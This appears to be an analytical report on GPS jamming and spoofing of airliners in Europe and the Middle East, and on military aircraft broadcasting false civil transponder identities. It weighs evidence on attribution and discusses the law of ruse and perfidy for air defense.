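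*GNSS Vulnerabilities and Emerging Threats* (Berz, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's civil aviation agency, gives figures for 397 flights from Europe to America that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea in the summer of 2024. About 74 percent of the flights were broadcasting a NIC of 7 or better once they had left the area. Others recovered at various points over Europe. About 10 percent were still broadcasting a NIC of 0 when they entered Atlantic airspace, hours after the spoofing.

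*Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), by the airlines' trade association IATA, reached a similar result with a larger sample of about 370,000 flights. Receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases. An airliner covers about 450 kilometers in that time, so an air-defense system well outside the affected area can receive bad reports from aircraft that flew through the interference.

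A NIC of 0 marks the report as unreliable, but according to a 2024 paper for an ICAO working group, a receiver could look normal to the crew after spoofing and still contain false data. Some operators try to prevent this. Artur Rodionov, who flies small passenger aircraft for an Estonian charter company, told the BBC that its pilots disconnect GPS from the other navigation equipment before they enter areas known for interference.

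### False circles and false approaches

Lo and colleagues collected ADS-B reports from volunteers' receivers around the world and searched them for position changes that no airliner could have flown. The false positions often formed patterns. Near Smolensk, aircraft crossing the region at cruising speed reported positions that circled the city. Elsewhere in Russia in March 2025, the reported tracks included semicircles, straight lines and an eleven-sided polygon. The Russian patterns were 2 to 11 kilometers across.

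The spoofers may have been trying to stop cruise missiles or fixed-wing drones. Lo and colleagues argue that patterns of this size and speed suit those targets better than small consumer drones. The circles were only 60 to 400 meters across in Myanmar, where opposition forces use small commercial drones, and about 300 meters across on the border between India and Pakistan.

The argument from speed is weaker than the one from size because the paper gives the speed around the Smolensk circles as about 200 kilometers an hour in one place and about 200 knots (370 kilometers an hour) in another. The lower figure is close to the cruising speed of a Shahed-136 attack drone, which the paper puts at 185 kilometers an hour, and the higher figure is twice that. Both are far too slow for an airliner en route, which typically flies at about 900 kilometers an hour, so the discrepancy does not affect the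 conclusion that the tracks were false.

Aircraft over the Black Sea appeared to be approaching airports in Crimea. A Qatar Airways Airbus A350 near Kaliningrad produced a similar track in March 2025. Its reported position followed about three quarters of a circle and then a straight line north, which Lo and colleagues think may imitate the final approach to a runway. On a display that plots only latitude and longitude, such a track could pass for an ordinary landing, but the reported altitude should look odd because the pressure sensor would still report cruising height.

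These data are incomplete. A spoofed message does not contain the aircraft's true position, so the Stanford team had to estimate it, usually from the positions before and after. Few volunteers operate receivers in Russia, and few foreign airlines now fly there, so the team could not tell whether a spoofer was transmitting continuously or only when an airliner passed. Detections on the border between India and Pakistan stopped briefly in April and May 2025, during fighting between the two countries. Lo and colleagues attribute the gap to airlines avoiding the area, which left no aircraft messages to analyze.

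### The British defense secretary's flight

On May 21, 2026, a Royal Air Force jet was bringing John Healey, the British defense secretary, home from Estonia when the position reported by its transponder jumped 300 kilometers within seconds, to a lake near St. Petersburg, Russia. The new data showed the jet moving at 11 kilometers an hour, according to El Mostrador's *La invisible guerra aérea por el control de los GPS*, a Spanish edition of a BBC World Service report.

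The jump to a specific false location points to spoofing, because a jammed receiver loses its position. The first press accounts called the incident jamming, and the jet may have encountered both. The pilots had to use an older, less precise navigation system, and Kyiv Independent's *UK defense secretary's plane hit by suspected Russian GPS jamming* reported that satellite navigation was lost for the entire three-hour flight. Most of that route was far from Russia, so the aircraft's equipment had probably failed to recover from the interference.

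The ministry blamed "reckless Russian interference", but AFP's *Jet carrying UK defence secretary had signal jammed near Russia* (2026) reports that the ministry did not confirm who was behind the incident or whether anyone had targeted the jet. SkAI Data Services, a Swiss company that uses ADS-B data to detect interference, told the BBC that more than 100 passenger aircraft also broadcast false positions because of spoofing that day, which makes deliberate targeting less likely.

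Healey's jet was a military aircraft, but the airliners near it were also sending corrupted position reports. An air-defense operator who relied on ADS-B alone would have seen a British government jet inside Russia and nothing at its real position over Estonia.

### The Baltic

The case against Russia is strongest in the Baltic, because researchers have located a source of interference there. Lo and colleagues date the first jamming from Kaliningrad to about 2022 or 2023 and the start of regular spoofing to around November 9, 2024. Felux and colleagues first observed significant spoofing later that month. They identified more than 3,000 affected flights, including 150 on December 30.

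A spoofer can simulate any location, so the false positions inside Kaliningrad did not show where the transmitter was. Felux and colleagues estimated its location from the aircraft's last good positions before the spoofing. Aircraft at the same height should come into view of a ground transmitter at the same distance from it, so these positions should lie on a circle centered on the transmitter. The team fitted a circle to 284 such positions from aircraft flying between 35,000 and 40,000 feet. Its radius was about 220 kilometers, and its center was in Kaliningrad.

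This is good evidence of the transmitter's region but not its exact site. The team accepted gaps of up to five minutes between the last good position and the first false one, long enough for an airliner to fly 75 kilometers. The method also assumes a single transmitter. Lo and colleagues found that some false patterns affected aircraft in only one direction from Kaliningrad, while others affected aircraft in roughly all directions. This could mean one spoofer working in different ways or several antennas.

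Sweden, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland reported to ICAO that jamming and spoofing had disrupted nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025. According to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*, the flights belonged to 365 airlines, and the six countries traced the interference to Kaliningrad, St. Petersburg, Smolensk and Rostov. TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace* (2025) reported that interference affected 27.4 percent of flights in the region in April, and more than 40 percent in some areas. Neither article explains how the governments located the sources. All six governments are at odds with Russia over its war in Ukraine, so the academic work on Kaliningrad provides a separate check on part of their list.

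SkAI's figures for the Baltic, cited in the BBC's report on spoofing, more than tripled from 17,243 cases in 2024 to 59,447 in 2025, or about 160 a day. The BBC notes that the rise coincided with the growing use of drone attacks in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Hunt's CNN article, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, reports that Finland's transport and communications agency received 1,704 reports of GPS interference in 2025 and another 421 in the first two months of 2026. At that rate, the 2026 total would be about 50% higher than the 2025 total.

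After the six countries submitted their data, ICAO expressed "serious concern" about flight safety, Charter97 (2025) reported. In October 2025, ICAO formally condemned Russia and North Korea over satellite-navigation interference, according to Air Data News' *RAF jet loses GPS for three hours with UK defense secretary*.

Russia has said little about the jamming. *Researchers home in on origins of Russia's Baltic GPS jamming* (Indian Defense News, July 2025) described Russia as officially silent on the subject and noted that the jamming also heavily affected part of its own territory. This silence is weak evidence of guilt, since states rarely discuss their electronic warfare. A state that admitted interference could also make a legal argument for it. According to the BBC report, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio regulation, permits interference with GPS for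 security or defense, although it is deeply concerned about the danger to aircraft.

Evidence can be much weaker away from a known source of interference, as in a later incident over the North Sea. On November 9, 2026, about 140 flights lost GPS during 20 minutes of interference. The aviation intelligence group Hexbird placed the likely source about 190 miles off the English coast, where a Russian warship was escorting three cargo ships. LBC's *Russian warship suspected of jamming GPS on 140 flights off UK coast* quotes a former naval intelligence officer who considered the warship the most likely source. Hexbird could not confirm or rule out the convoy as the source, and French and Dutch naval vessels were reportedly following it.

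The Russian outlet InoSMI, which translates foreign press articles, published The Sun's account of the incident under a mocking headline, *Англичанка вновь винит Россию в своих бедах. На этот раз — с GPS* (2026), which accuses Britain of once again blaming Russia for its troubles. InoSMI complains that journalists and "experts" rushed to accuse Moscow. This is an editorial dismissal rather than an official denial, and the summary gives no other explanation for the lost signals.

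### The Black Sea

Spoofing over the Black Sea began affecting large numbers of airliners earlier than spoofing from Kaliningrad did. Felux and colleagues date widespread spoofing of aircraft to the autumn of 2023. Around May 2024, their system detected 1,000 to 1,500 spoofed flights a day worldwide, many of them over the Black Sea and the Middle East. By September, the total had dropped below 500 a day, mainly because spoofing declined in those two regions.

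In early August 2024, Ukrainian forces destroyed an oil platform in the Black Sea that a Ukrainian spokesperson said had housed a spoofer endangering civil navigation. Ukraine had an interest in saying so, but the spoofing patterns in the area changed after the strike and the daily number of affected aircraft fell, which supports the claim. Some aircraft were still affected, which Felux and colleagues attribute to other spoofers elsewhere.

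The apparent approaches to Crimean airports are also consistent with interference by Russian air defense, since Russia occupies Crimea and has reason to protect it from Ukrainian drones. They do not prove who was transmitting, for the same reason the false positions in Kaliningrad did not. The six-country report to ICAO listed Rostov, a Russian city near the Sea of Azov, as one of the sources of interference in the north. At Grozny, farther east, the crew of Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 lost GPS in December 2024, before missile damage brought the aircraft down.

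The best-known accusation in this part of Europe concerns a plane carrying Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, which reportedly lost GPS on its approach to Plovdiv, Bulgaria, on August 31, 2025. The EU said that Bulgarian authorities suspected "blatant interference" by Russia, according to Manx Radio's *RAF jet flying defence secretary has signal jammed near Russian border*. A Financial Times reporter on board wrote that the pilots had circled for almost an hour and landed using paper charts. Travel Tomorrow reported that Politico had contradicted this, citing tracking data from SkAI and others that put the delay at about ten minutes. The dispute over the delay makes the incident weak evidence for claims about the region, though a short delay does not rule out interference.

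In more recent figures, the Black Sea remains one of the worst areas. In late November 2026, EASA ranked flight information regions, the blocks into which the world's airspace is divided for air traffic control, by how often aircraft in them had broadcast poor NIC values over the previous 30 days. Ankara came first, and Sofia, Bucharest, Istanbul and Tbilisi were also in the top eight. IATA includes all five in its Black Sea area. Of the five, EASA marked spoofing only in Sofia and Bucharest. Ankara's region also extends to Turkey's borders with Syria, Iraq and Iran, so some of its interference is probably unrelated to the Black Sea.

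### The Middle East

In the eastern Mediterranean, spoofed airliners have typically reported being at Beirut or Cairo airport. Felux and colleagues describe a spoofer in the Middle East that was active almost all day, every day, in the summer of 2024, and afterwards only intermittently and for shorter periods. They do not name the state that operated it, and it cannot be inferred from the airports, which are only the locations that the counterfeit signals imitate.

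Spoofing in the Gulf rose much more abruptly. SkAI counted 14 affected flights there in January 2026, 99 in February, and 5,381 in March, after the US-Israeli war against Iran began on February 28. The March count may understate the increase in spoofing, because the war also restricted airspace and flights that avoided the area could not be counted.

The timing ties the interference to the war but does not show which side caused it, since every party to a war of missiles and drones has a reason to disrupt satellite navigation. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare specialist at the British think tank RUSI, told Sky News that Iran had bought jamming equipment from Russia and developed its own systems in the Gulf, so Iran had the means. Someone would have to locate the transmitters to attribute this interference as firmly as the interference from Kaliningrad, and SkAI's monthly counts do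 not show where the transmitters are.

The interference affects small aircraft differently. In April 2026 the British pilot Sam Rutherford was flying a four-seat aircraft from Saudi Arabia to Oman when its navigation systems and autopilot stopped working near the border with the United Arab Emirates. He suspected a fault in the aircraft until he learned that several airlines were reporting the same problem. He then flew by magnetic compass with help from air traffic control. The BBC report in El Mostrador attributes the failure to both jamming and spoofing. A light aircraft that loses its navigation systems this way may be off course as well as reporting a false position, so its pilot may not be able to correct the report.

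In November 2026, EASA's seven-day list ranked the United Arab Emirates second in the world for satellite-navigation interference and flagged spoofing there. The country was not on the 30-day list, which may mean the interference had only just begun or resumed.

### Why the totals differ

Published totals for satellite-navigation interference differ by a factor of ten or more, sometimes for the same region and year. Most of the difference comes from what each organization counts and how it collects the data.

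| Total | Area and period | What it counts | Origin of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 123,000 | Baltic region, January–April 2025 | Flights disrupted by jamming or spoofing | Six governments, in GPS World |
| 59,447 | Baltic region, 2025 | Cases of spoofing | SkAI's ADS-B analysis, in El Mostrador |
| 1,704 | Finland, 2025 | Reports of GPS interference | Finnish authorities, in Hunt |
| 5,381 | Gulf, March 2026 | Flights with spoofing | SkAI's ADS-B analysis, in El Mostrador |
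| About 1.5 million | Worldwide, August 2021–December 2025 | Losses of GPS signal | Data recorded on airliners, in IATA |

The six governments counted twice as many flights in four months as SkAI counted cases in the whole year. Both counts could be right, because the governments also counted jamming, which usually affects many more aircraft than spoofing. The difference matters for air defense because most of the 123,000 flights probably broadcast a degraded position or none, and only some broadcast a false one.

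IATA's 1.5 million GPS losses occurred over about 30.7 million flights, or roughly 49 per 1,000 flights. The share of flights affected could be lower than 4.9 percent, because one flight can lose GPS several times. The rate rose 43 percent, from 39.9 losses per 1,000 flights in 2023 to a provisional 57.1 in 2025. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, quotes an IATA safety report for a much steeper rise of 193 percent over the same period, across regions that include Eastern Europe and the Middle East. A worldwide average understates the rate in the worst-affected areas. IATA was still developing a measure of spoofing in February 2026, so its count of signal losses could miss an aircraft whose receiver continued to deliver a false position.

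Detecting interference from ADS-B data has its own biases. A system that looks for low NIC values will find jamming but can miss spoofing that leaves the NIC high, and one that looks for impossible jumps can miss a slow drift. Felux and colleagues keep only false locations that several aircraft report, which removes random errors but also attacks on a single aircraft. They acknowledge that a capable military attacker could steer one chosen aircraft gradually off course without their system detecting it. Two of the co-authors also work for SkAI, so the agreement between their findings and SkAI's figures is not independent confirmation.

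Spoofing affected 1,500 flights a day worldwide at its peak in 2024 and about 500 at the end of that year. Benoit Figuet, SkAI's founder, told CNN in April 2026 that GPS interference affected about 900 flights a day, and the BBC reported an average of more than 800 for the year so far. These figures do not form a single trend, because the 2024 figures cover only spoofing, while the BBC's average also includes jamming.

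Counts of pilot reports are by far the lowest. Berz, who heads navigation at the European air traffic organization Eurocontrol, compared pilots' reports with detected interference for each month from December 2025 to May 2026. Pilots reported 2.6 to 8.1 percent of the detected events, depending on the month. Berz does not name the airspace in the slides, so these percentages may not apply everywhere.

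The North Sea incident fits this range. Seven flights told Dutch air traffic control that they had lost GPS, or 5 percent of the 140 that Hexbird counted. Hexbird believed that about 40 of the aircraft were in or near British-controlled airspace, but the British air traffic control provider said it had received no reports.

Pilots may notice interference without reporting it. Finnair's chief flight instructor told CNN that most of the airline's southbound flights from Helsinki encounter interference and called it a daily nuisance. Under guidance that EASA publishes, airlines need not report jamming that had no effect on safety, because the volume of reports had become a burden and ADS-B gives a more complete count. They should still report every case of spoofing. A fall in jamming reports could therefore reflect the guidance rather than less interference. An air-defense planner who used pilot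 reports to estimate how many airliners broadcast bad positions would greatly underestimate the number.

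## Have military aircraft broadcast civil identities, and is it lawful?

Checking broadcasts against radar does not expose a military aircraft that reports its true position under a false civil identity. The best-documented recent cases involve a Chinese drone and American reconnaissance aircraft. The law of war has the clearest rules on such disguises, but it did not govern those flights because neither country was at war with the states its aircraft were flying past.

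### A drone with other aircraft's addresses

From August 2025 to February 2026, at least 23 flights appeared on the tracking website Flightradar24 under the call sign YILO4200 while transmitting other aircraft's 24-bit addresses. Reuters published this count in February 2026, in a report The Jerusalem Post carried. The aircraft mostly appeared as an Ilyushin Il-62 cargo jet of Rada Airlines, a Belarusian company under US sanctions. It also appeared as a Royal Air Force Typhoon fighter, a North Korean Il-62 passenger jet and an anonymous Gulfstream executive jet. On February 15, 2026, over northwest China, it appeared as a Pilatus PC-12, a small turboprop.

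Four open-source analysts told Reuters that the call sign came from a Wing Loong 2, a Chinese military drone that resembles the American Reaper and has a wingspan of 20.5 meters. Amelia Smith, who tracks flights online, first linked the call sign to the drone using flight data, state press reports and government announcements. Satellite images show large drones parked at Boao airport on the island of Hainan, where the South China Sea flights began. The analysts did not know which Chinese agency was operating the drone.

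The way the drone flew showed that it was not an Il-62. It often stayed up for hours, flying star and hourglass patterns over the same stretches of sea, as a surveillance drone would. An Il-62 is a four-engined jet that cruises at roughly 850 kilometers an hour, more than twice the top speed of a propeller-driven Wing Loong 2. George Allison, editor of the UK Defence Journal, noticed the same mismatch when the drone used the identity of the Typhoon ZK334. Its speed and altitude suited a medium-altitude drone, and it never accelerated, climbed or turned like a fighter.

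Reuters describes a flight with a Typhoon's address in early August, but C4Defence, a Turkish defense magazine, summarized Allison's article on November 22, 2025. The drone therefore seems to have used the Typhoon identity more than once. Allison gives the call sign as YILO2400, which may be a mistake or a second call sign.

The PC-12 would have been a much better disguise. It is not much smaller than the drone and, like the drone, is a propeller aircraft that can fly slowly, so speed alone might not have exposed the substitution. The hours of circling would still have looked odd for a passenger aircraft.

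On November 18 the drone was in flight, broadcasting the address of Rada's Il-62, when the real Il-62 took off near Belarus for Tehran. Two aircraft can share an address by mistake, so this doesn't prove intent. The flight of August 5–6 is better evidence. The drone started with the Typhoon's address, switched to those of three other aircraft over about 20 minutes, and was using the Rada jet's address when it landed. A badly configured transponder would more likely send the same wrong address throughout.

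Allison had considered two explanations possible: a misconfigured transponder on a drone undergoing trials, or a deliberate test. Ian Petchenik, Flightradar24's communications director, told Reuters that the flight patterns and the choice of addresses did not look like a programming mistake. He said the site had previously seen only miscodings that appeared accidental, nonexistent addresses and corrupted data.

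The drone's transmissions fit a trial of the technique, or an operator who did not mind being noticed, better than a serious attempt at concealment. China's military usually flies its drones without transmitting a call sign or an address, which would have kept this one off Flightradar24. Instead, the drone kept one call sign while changing addresses, which allowed analysts to link its flights.

### What analysts inferred about Taiwan

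Military attachés and security analysts told Reuters that the flights appeared to be testing decoys for a possible invasion of Taiwan. When laid over a map of Taiwan, the 23 flight paths pass several places of military interest, mostly around Taipei but also along the southern coast, and their eastern legs reach toward Japanese and American bases in Okinawa. Alexander Neill, a fellow at the Pacific Forum in Hawaii, called the overlay "a compelling image" and saw the flights as extensive rehearsals.

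The overlay is weak evidence. Long, looping tracks from 23 flights cover much of any map, and Taiwan has many military sites, so some tracks would pass near some sites by chance. A fair comparison would place the same tracks over Taiwan at random positions and angles and count how often they matched the sites as closely. Reuters mentions no such comparison. Ordinary drone surveillance could also explain the actual routes, which cross waters near Chinese submarine bases and run toward the Bashi Channel, between Taiwan and the Philippines.

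Reuters' sources thought the disguise was unlikely to fully deceive air traffic controllers or military radars, but that it might waste a defender's time in a conflict, conceal sensitive surveillance or serve as propaganda. Neill argued that even milliseconds count in a highly automated conflict, but the Reuters report includes no measurement of the delay a false address would cause.

China's defense ministry did not answer Reuters' questions about the flights, and the drone's manufacturer declined to comment. The Pentagon and Rada Airlines did not respond either, and Britain's defense ministry said it could not comment on the use of its fighter's identity.

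### China's accusation against the United States

Five years before the first YILO4200 flights, China accused the United States of the same practice. On September 16, 2020, foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin said, citing incomplete data, that US reconnaissance aircraft had impersonated other countries' civil aircraft over the South China Sea more than a hundred times since January. He called it an "old trick" that violated international aviation rules and threatened the security of China and its neighbors. The transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on September 16, 2020* (2020), does not list the flights.

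The detailed evidence came from a Beijing think tank, the South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative (SCSPI), whose advisory board includes serving Chinese officers. SCSPI's *Confirmed, US Surveillance Aircraft Masked as Malaysian Planes to Spy on China* (2020) describes flights on three consecutive days:

- On September 8, an RC-135W, a large four-engined aircraft that collects electronic signals, left Kadena air base in Japan. A "Malaysian" aircraft with the address 750548 then appeared on the same route and patrolled between Hainan and the Paracel Islands.
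- On September 9, an RC-135S left Kadena and stopped transmitting. An aircraft with another Malaysian address, 752B29, circled over the Yellow Sea from 5 to 11 a.m.
- On September 10, an aircraft with the address 755CB7 came within 60 nautical miles of Guangdong. On leaving the South China Sea it switched back to AE01CE, an American military address.

The evidence is clearest for the September 10 flight, because the original address returned at the end. For the other two flights, SCSPI relied on matching routes and times. Steffan Watkins, a Canadian researcher, checked the claims against several tracking databases and photographs and agreed with them. His check matters because the Chinese sources partly rely on each other. SCSPI cites Wang's statement as confirmation of its findings, and Liu reported in *US spy planes posing as airliners 'serious threat' in South China Sea* that Wang's remarks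 appeared to confirm them. Malaysia had neither confirmed nor responded to the claim.

No public evidence supports Wang's figure of a hundred. SCSPI's *60 Sorties of US Surveillance Planes Flew "Upwind" to Spy on China* counts six cases in September 2020. Three used Malaysian addresses, one used a Philippine address and two used unassigned addresses. At six a month, there would have been about 50 cases from January to mid-September. The Chinese military may have recorded flights that volunteers' receivers missed, so Wang's figure could be right, but outsiders cannot check it.

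American officials neither confirmed nor denied the practice. General Kenneth Wilsbach, who commanded US air forces in the Pacific, objected to the word "spoofing", according to Asia Times. He said the crew had followed the rules for international airspace that day. After the flight with the Philippine address, the Philippine national security adviser, Hermogenes Esperon, said the incident could "incriminate" his country and asked the US embassy to explain it.

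### Whom the American codes could have fooled

The journalist David Cenciotti accepted that the Americans had used false addresses but rejected China's explanation. In The Aviationist's *Yes, U.S. RC-135s Have Used Bogus Hex Codes* (2020), he argued that the aircraft stayed visible on radar and that air defenses identify a track from its flight plan, diplomatic clearance and history, and can send a fighter to look if doubts remain. Reconnaissance aircraft may also fly in international airspace with their transponders off, so they don't need a false address. Robert Hopkins, a former RC-135 commander, told him that the false addresses gave "ZERO operational advantage" and were probably meant to confuse hobbyists who follow military flights online.

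Mark Valencia, a maritime policy analyst, described a possible advantage of even a brief disguise. Forces that see a spy plane coming will probably stop transmitting, he wrote, but if they mistake it for a civil flight, they may continue and let it record their signals. Valencia (2020), in *How U.S. Spy Flights Against China Undermine the International Order*, notes that the aircraft have frames similar to an old Boeing airliner's and sometimes follow commercial routes toward China. SCSPI adds that a large aircraft with no transponder signal stands out among airliners, whereas one with a civil address looks much like the rest.

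Cenciotti's claim that no air defense identifies an aircraft by its transponder is too broad, because US doctrine includes transponder codes among its means of positive identification. But a Chinese radar crew that had tracked the aircraft since it left Kadena would hardly be fooled by a change of transponder address during the flight. Valencia's explanation is most plausible for a unit that has just detected the aircraft and has no link to the wider radar picture.

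Hopkins also said that the codes were random and that a single one had happened to fall in Malaysia's range. SCSPI's count makes this unlikely. ICAO, which allocates the addresses in national blocks, gives Malaysia 32,768 of the 16.8 million, or one in 512. (The Aviationist gives a smaller block, which would leave out two of the three codes.) If someone had drawn six addresses at random from all the possible values, the chance of at least three being Malaysian would be

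20 × (1/512)³ ≈ 1 in 6.7 million

where 20 is the number of ways to pick three flights out of six. Many other countries have blocks of the same size and would have looked just as suspicious, but that does not make a coincidence plausible. Someone probably chose the block.

In an earlier case, an American RC-135 over the Persian Gulf in July 2019 also used a local address, 730000, the first in Iran's block. But another RC-135 had used a German address off Venezuela that February, so the crews did not always pick a local nationality.

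Hopkins may still be right that nobody meant to imitate a particular airliner. SCSPI concedes that the impersonated aircraft "usually do not exist". Valencia writes of codes assigned to a Malaysian civil plane and a Philippine airliner, which goes beyond SCSPI's evidence. The American flights borrowed a nationality, unlike the Chinese drone, which used the identities of real aircraft.

### Disguise, masking and mistakes

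A military aircraft can broadcast a wrong address even when no one intends to deceive an air defense. McCallie (2011), in *Exploring Potential ADS-B Vulnerabilities in the FAA's NextGen Air Transportation System*, explains that military and special government flights may change their 24-bit address to make them harder to track. Allowing these changes also leads to mistakes. McCallie wrote that American military aircraft in Europe were "routinely flying with duplicate 24 bit ICAO codes", which he attributed to human error.

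He gives no count and does not say whether the duplicates belonged to other military aircraft or to civil ones. Still, his observation is a warning that a shared address can be an accident, even when a military crew had permission to change its aircraft's code.

| Kind of wrong address | Example | What it says about intent |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed from a real aircraft | YILO4200 as Rada's Il-62 | Strong evidence of disguise if the aircraft switches between several |
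| Invented, within a country's block | The "Malaysian" RC-135s | Suggests a false nationality, for whatever audience |
| Masked with an unassigned value | Two of SCSPI's six cases | Hides which aircraft it is without imitating another |
| Mistyped | An installer enters one wrong digit | None |
| Duplicated by mistake | US military aircraft in Europe | None |

Two clues help separate these cases. A typing error usually leaves most of the address intact, but AE01CE and 750548 differ in five of their six digits. An error also tends to persist until someone corrects it, whereas a change in mid-flight requires action by the crew, a ground operator or a program. A defender who has just detected the aircraft and does not know its proper address can use neither clue.

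### The law in peacetime

The rules against perfidy, a treacherous kind of deception, apply only in armed conflict. Outside armed conflict, the main treaty is the Chicago Convention of 1944, which governs international civil aviation. It largely exempts military aircraft, but Article 3 requires states to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they issue rules for their own military flights, and forbids military aircraft from flying over another state's territory without permission.

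Wang did not say which aviation rule the United States had broken. Valencia strongly criticizes the American flights but does not call them illegal. He writes that if the practice "is not against international law, it should be". He thinks it may violate the duty of due regard or amount to an "abuse of rights", meaning the use of a right for a purpose it was not meant to serve.

Whether a flight shows due regard depends on the danger it creates for others. Secondary radar and collision-avoidance equipment use the address to tell aircraft apart, so two aircraft with the same address in the same area could interfere with both systems. An address that nobody else uses avoids this problem, and the Chinese drone near Hainan was too far from the Il-62 near Belarus to cause it. The more serious danger is that a defender who has learned to distrust a country's civil addresses may distrust a real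 airliner. If creating that danger breaches due regard, the Chinese flights breach it as much as the American ones that China condemned.

### Ruse and perfidy

Deceiving the enemy in war is generally lawful. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary "by resort to perfidy".

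Deception is perfidy only if it leads an adversary to believe that the law of war entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, and the deceiver intends to betray that belief. The article lists pretending to be a civilian as an example. Painting a bomber to blend into the sea hides its position but leaves the enemy free to shoot at it, whereas disguising it as an airliner exploits the enemy's legal duty not to shoot. The rule exists because defenders would stop trusting airliners if enough attackers did this.

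More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including China, Russia and the United Kingdom. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. The country is still bound by an older rule in the Hague Regulations of 1907, which forbids killing or wounding "treacherously" and does not mention capture. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the ban on perfidy, including its use to capture an enemy, as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

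Customary law could matter in a war over Taiwan because Article 37 covers only international armed conflicts. China regards Taiwan as its own territory, so it might deny that the Protocol applied to fighting between its forces and Taiwan's. The ICRC considers the customary ban to apply in civil wars as well.

Two expert manuals, neither of them a treaty, deal with aircraft more directly. Harvard's Program on Humanitarian Policy and Conflict Research (HPCR) published the *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* in 2009. An international group of experts adopted it by consensus as a restatement of existing law. Military lawyers use it. *Law of Air and Missile Warfare*, a teaching manual by Melzer and Boothby for the Swiss defense department, cites the HPCR manual's rules by number alongside the Protocol.

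Under HPCR, only military aircraft may carry out attacks, and a military aircraft must bear the military markings of its state. These markings are physical, so a drone with the right insignia on its wings remains a military aircraft even if its transponder broadcasts a civil identity. The false address falls under the rules on deception. HPCR treats false military codes as a lawful ruse, but gives posing as a civil or neutral aircraft as an example of perfidy. The manual also forbids misusing distress codes, whether or not the misuse is perfidious.

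The drone's identities would therefore have different consequences in a war. Posing as an RAF Typhoon would mean using a false military code if Britain were one of China's enemies, but feigning neutral status if Britain were neutral. The Rada cargo jet and the PC-12 would be false civil identities in either case.

The second manual, the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL) in Italy, is stricter. It prohibits military aircraft from feigning civilian or neutral status at any time, whether or not anyone is harmed. But it allows warships to sail under a false flag as long as they do not attack under it.

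### The same disguise on two missions

Suppose that during a war a drone approaches the enemy's coast while broadcasting the address of a cargo jet. On one mission it photographs a harbor and leaves. On another it fires a missile at a ship there and kills some of the crew.

| Rule | Surveillance flight | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Article 37 | Normally no breach, since nobody dies, suffers injury or is captured | Breach |
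| HPCR manual | Its ban also depends on harm to an adversary | Perfidy |
| San Remo manual | Breach | Breach |

The attack is a clear case of perfidy because the defenders held their fire believing the law required it, the operator intended to exploit that belief, and people died as a result. The case is less clear if the missile misses or destroys only an unoccupied radar, because Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing by perfidy, and none of these has happened. Under the San Remo Manual, however, launching an attack while feigning civilian status is perfidious whatever the missile hits.

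The surveillance flight is harder to judge if its photographs guide a strike an hour later. Lawyers generally read "by resort to" as requiring a fairly direct link between the deception and the harm. The link is direct if the drone itself marks the target for another aircraft's missile, but probably not if its pictures are one of several sources for a strike the next day.

Analysts suspect that YILO4200 served as a decoy, a role that falls between the two missions. Decoys are lawful, and using a drone to imitate a bomber and draw fire is a traditional ruse. But if the drone poses as a cargo jet to make defenders hesitate while other aircraft attack, this uses civilian protection to help kill. Whether that breaches Article 37 depends on how much the hesitation contributed to the deaths, which investigators would struggle to establish.

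### What the defender must do

A military aircraft gains no legal protection by posing as a civilian one. In a war it remains a lawful target, and the defender's legal risk is in mistaking a real civilian aircraft for a disguised military one. Article 51 of the Protocol states explicitly that one side's perfidy does not release the other from its duties toward civilians. An air-defense crew that has just lost a ship to a military aircraft disguised as a cargo jet must therefore still identify the next apparent cargo jet before firing.

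Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. Defensive fire counts as an attack under the Protocol. But Article 49 limits these detailed rules mainly to warfare that may affect civilians on land, which complicates applying them to air defense. Article 57 separately sets a looser requirement of "all reasonable precautions" for operations in the air. According to the ICRC, specific law on air warfare governs only attacks on targets in the air and the protection of aircraft.

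HPCR's manual fills much of this gap. Before attacking an aircraft in flight, the attacker must take all feasible precautions to verify that it is a military objective, using the best means available given how immediate the threat is. The manual lists evidence that may bear on the question:

- what a pilot or observer can see, and any answer to a radio warning;
- the aircraft's infrared, radar and electronic signatures;
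- its identification modes and codes;
- its height, speed, route and formation;
- information from air traffic control about expected flights.

A transponder address belongs to the third item, so a crew that relied on it alone to judge an aircraft civil or military would ignore most of the list. How many of the other checks are feasible depends on the time available. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that it understood "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A crew with ten minutes can call air traffic control or ask for a fighter, but a crew facing a missile seconds away may have only the track's speed and direction to go on.

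Some doubt will often remain. Article 50 requires the parties to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 extends a similar presumption to objects normally used for civilian purposes, but it covers doubt about how an object is being used, such as a school that soldiers may be using. An air-defense crew usually doubts whether the object is an airliner at all. HPCR also presumes, in case of doubt, that a civilian airliner is not contributing to military action, but this too helps most once the crew knows the aircraft is a civilian airliner.

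The United States long disputed that customary law contained such a presumption. In 2023 the Defense Department revised its law-of-war manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. None of these texts sets a percentage of certainty, but they rule out treating the absence of proof as proof, so a missing IFF reply, for example, cannot rebut the presumption.

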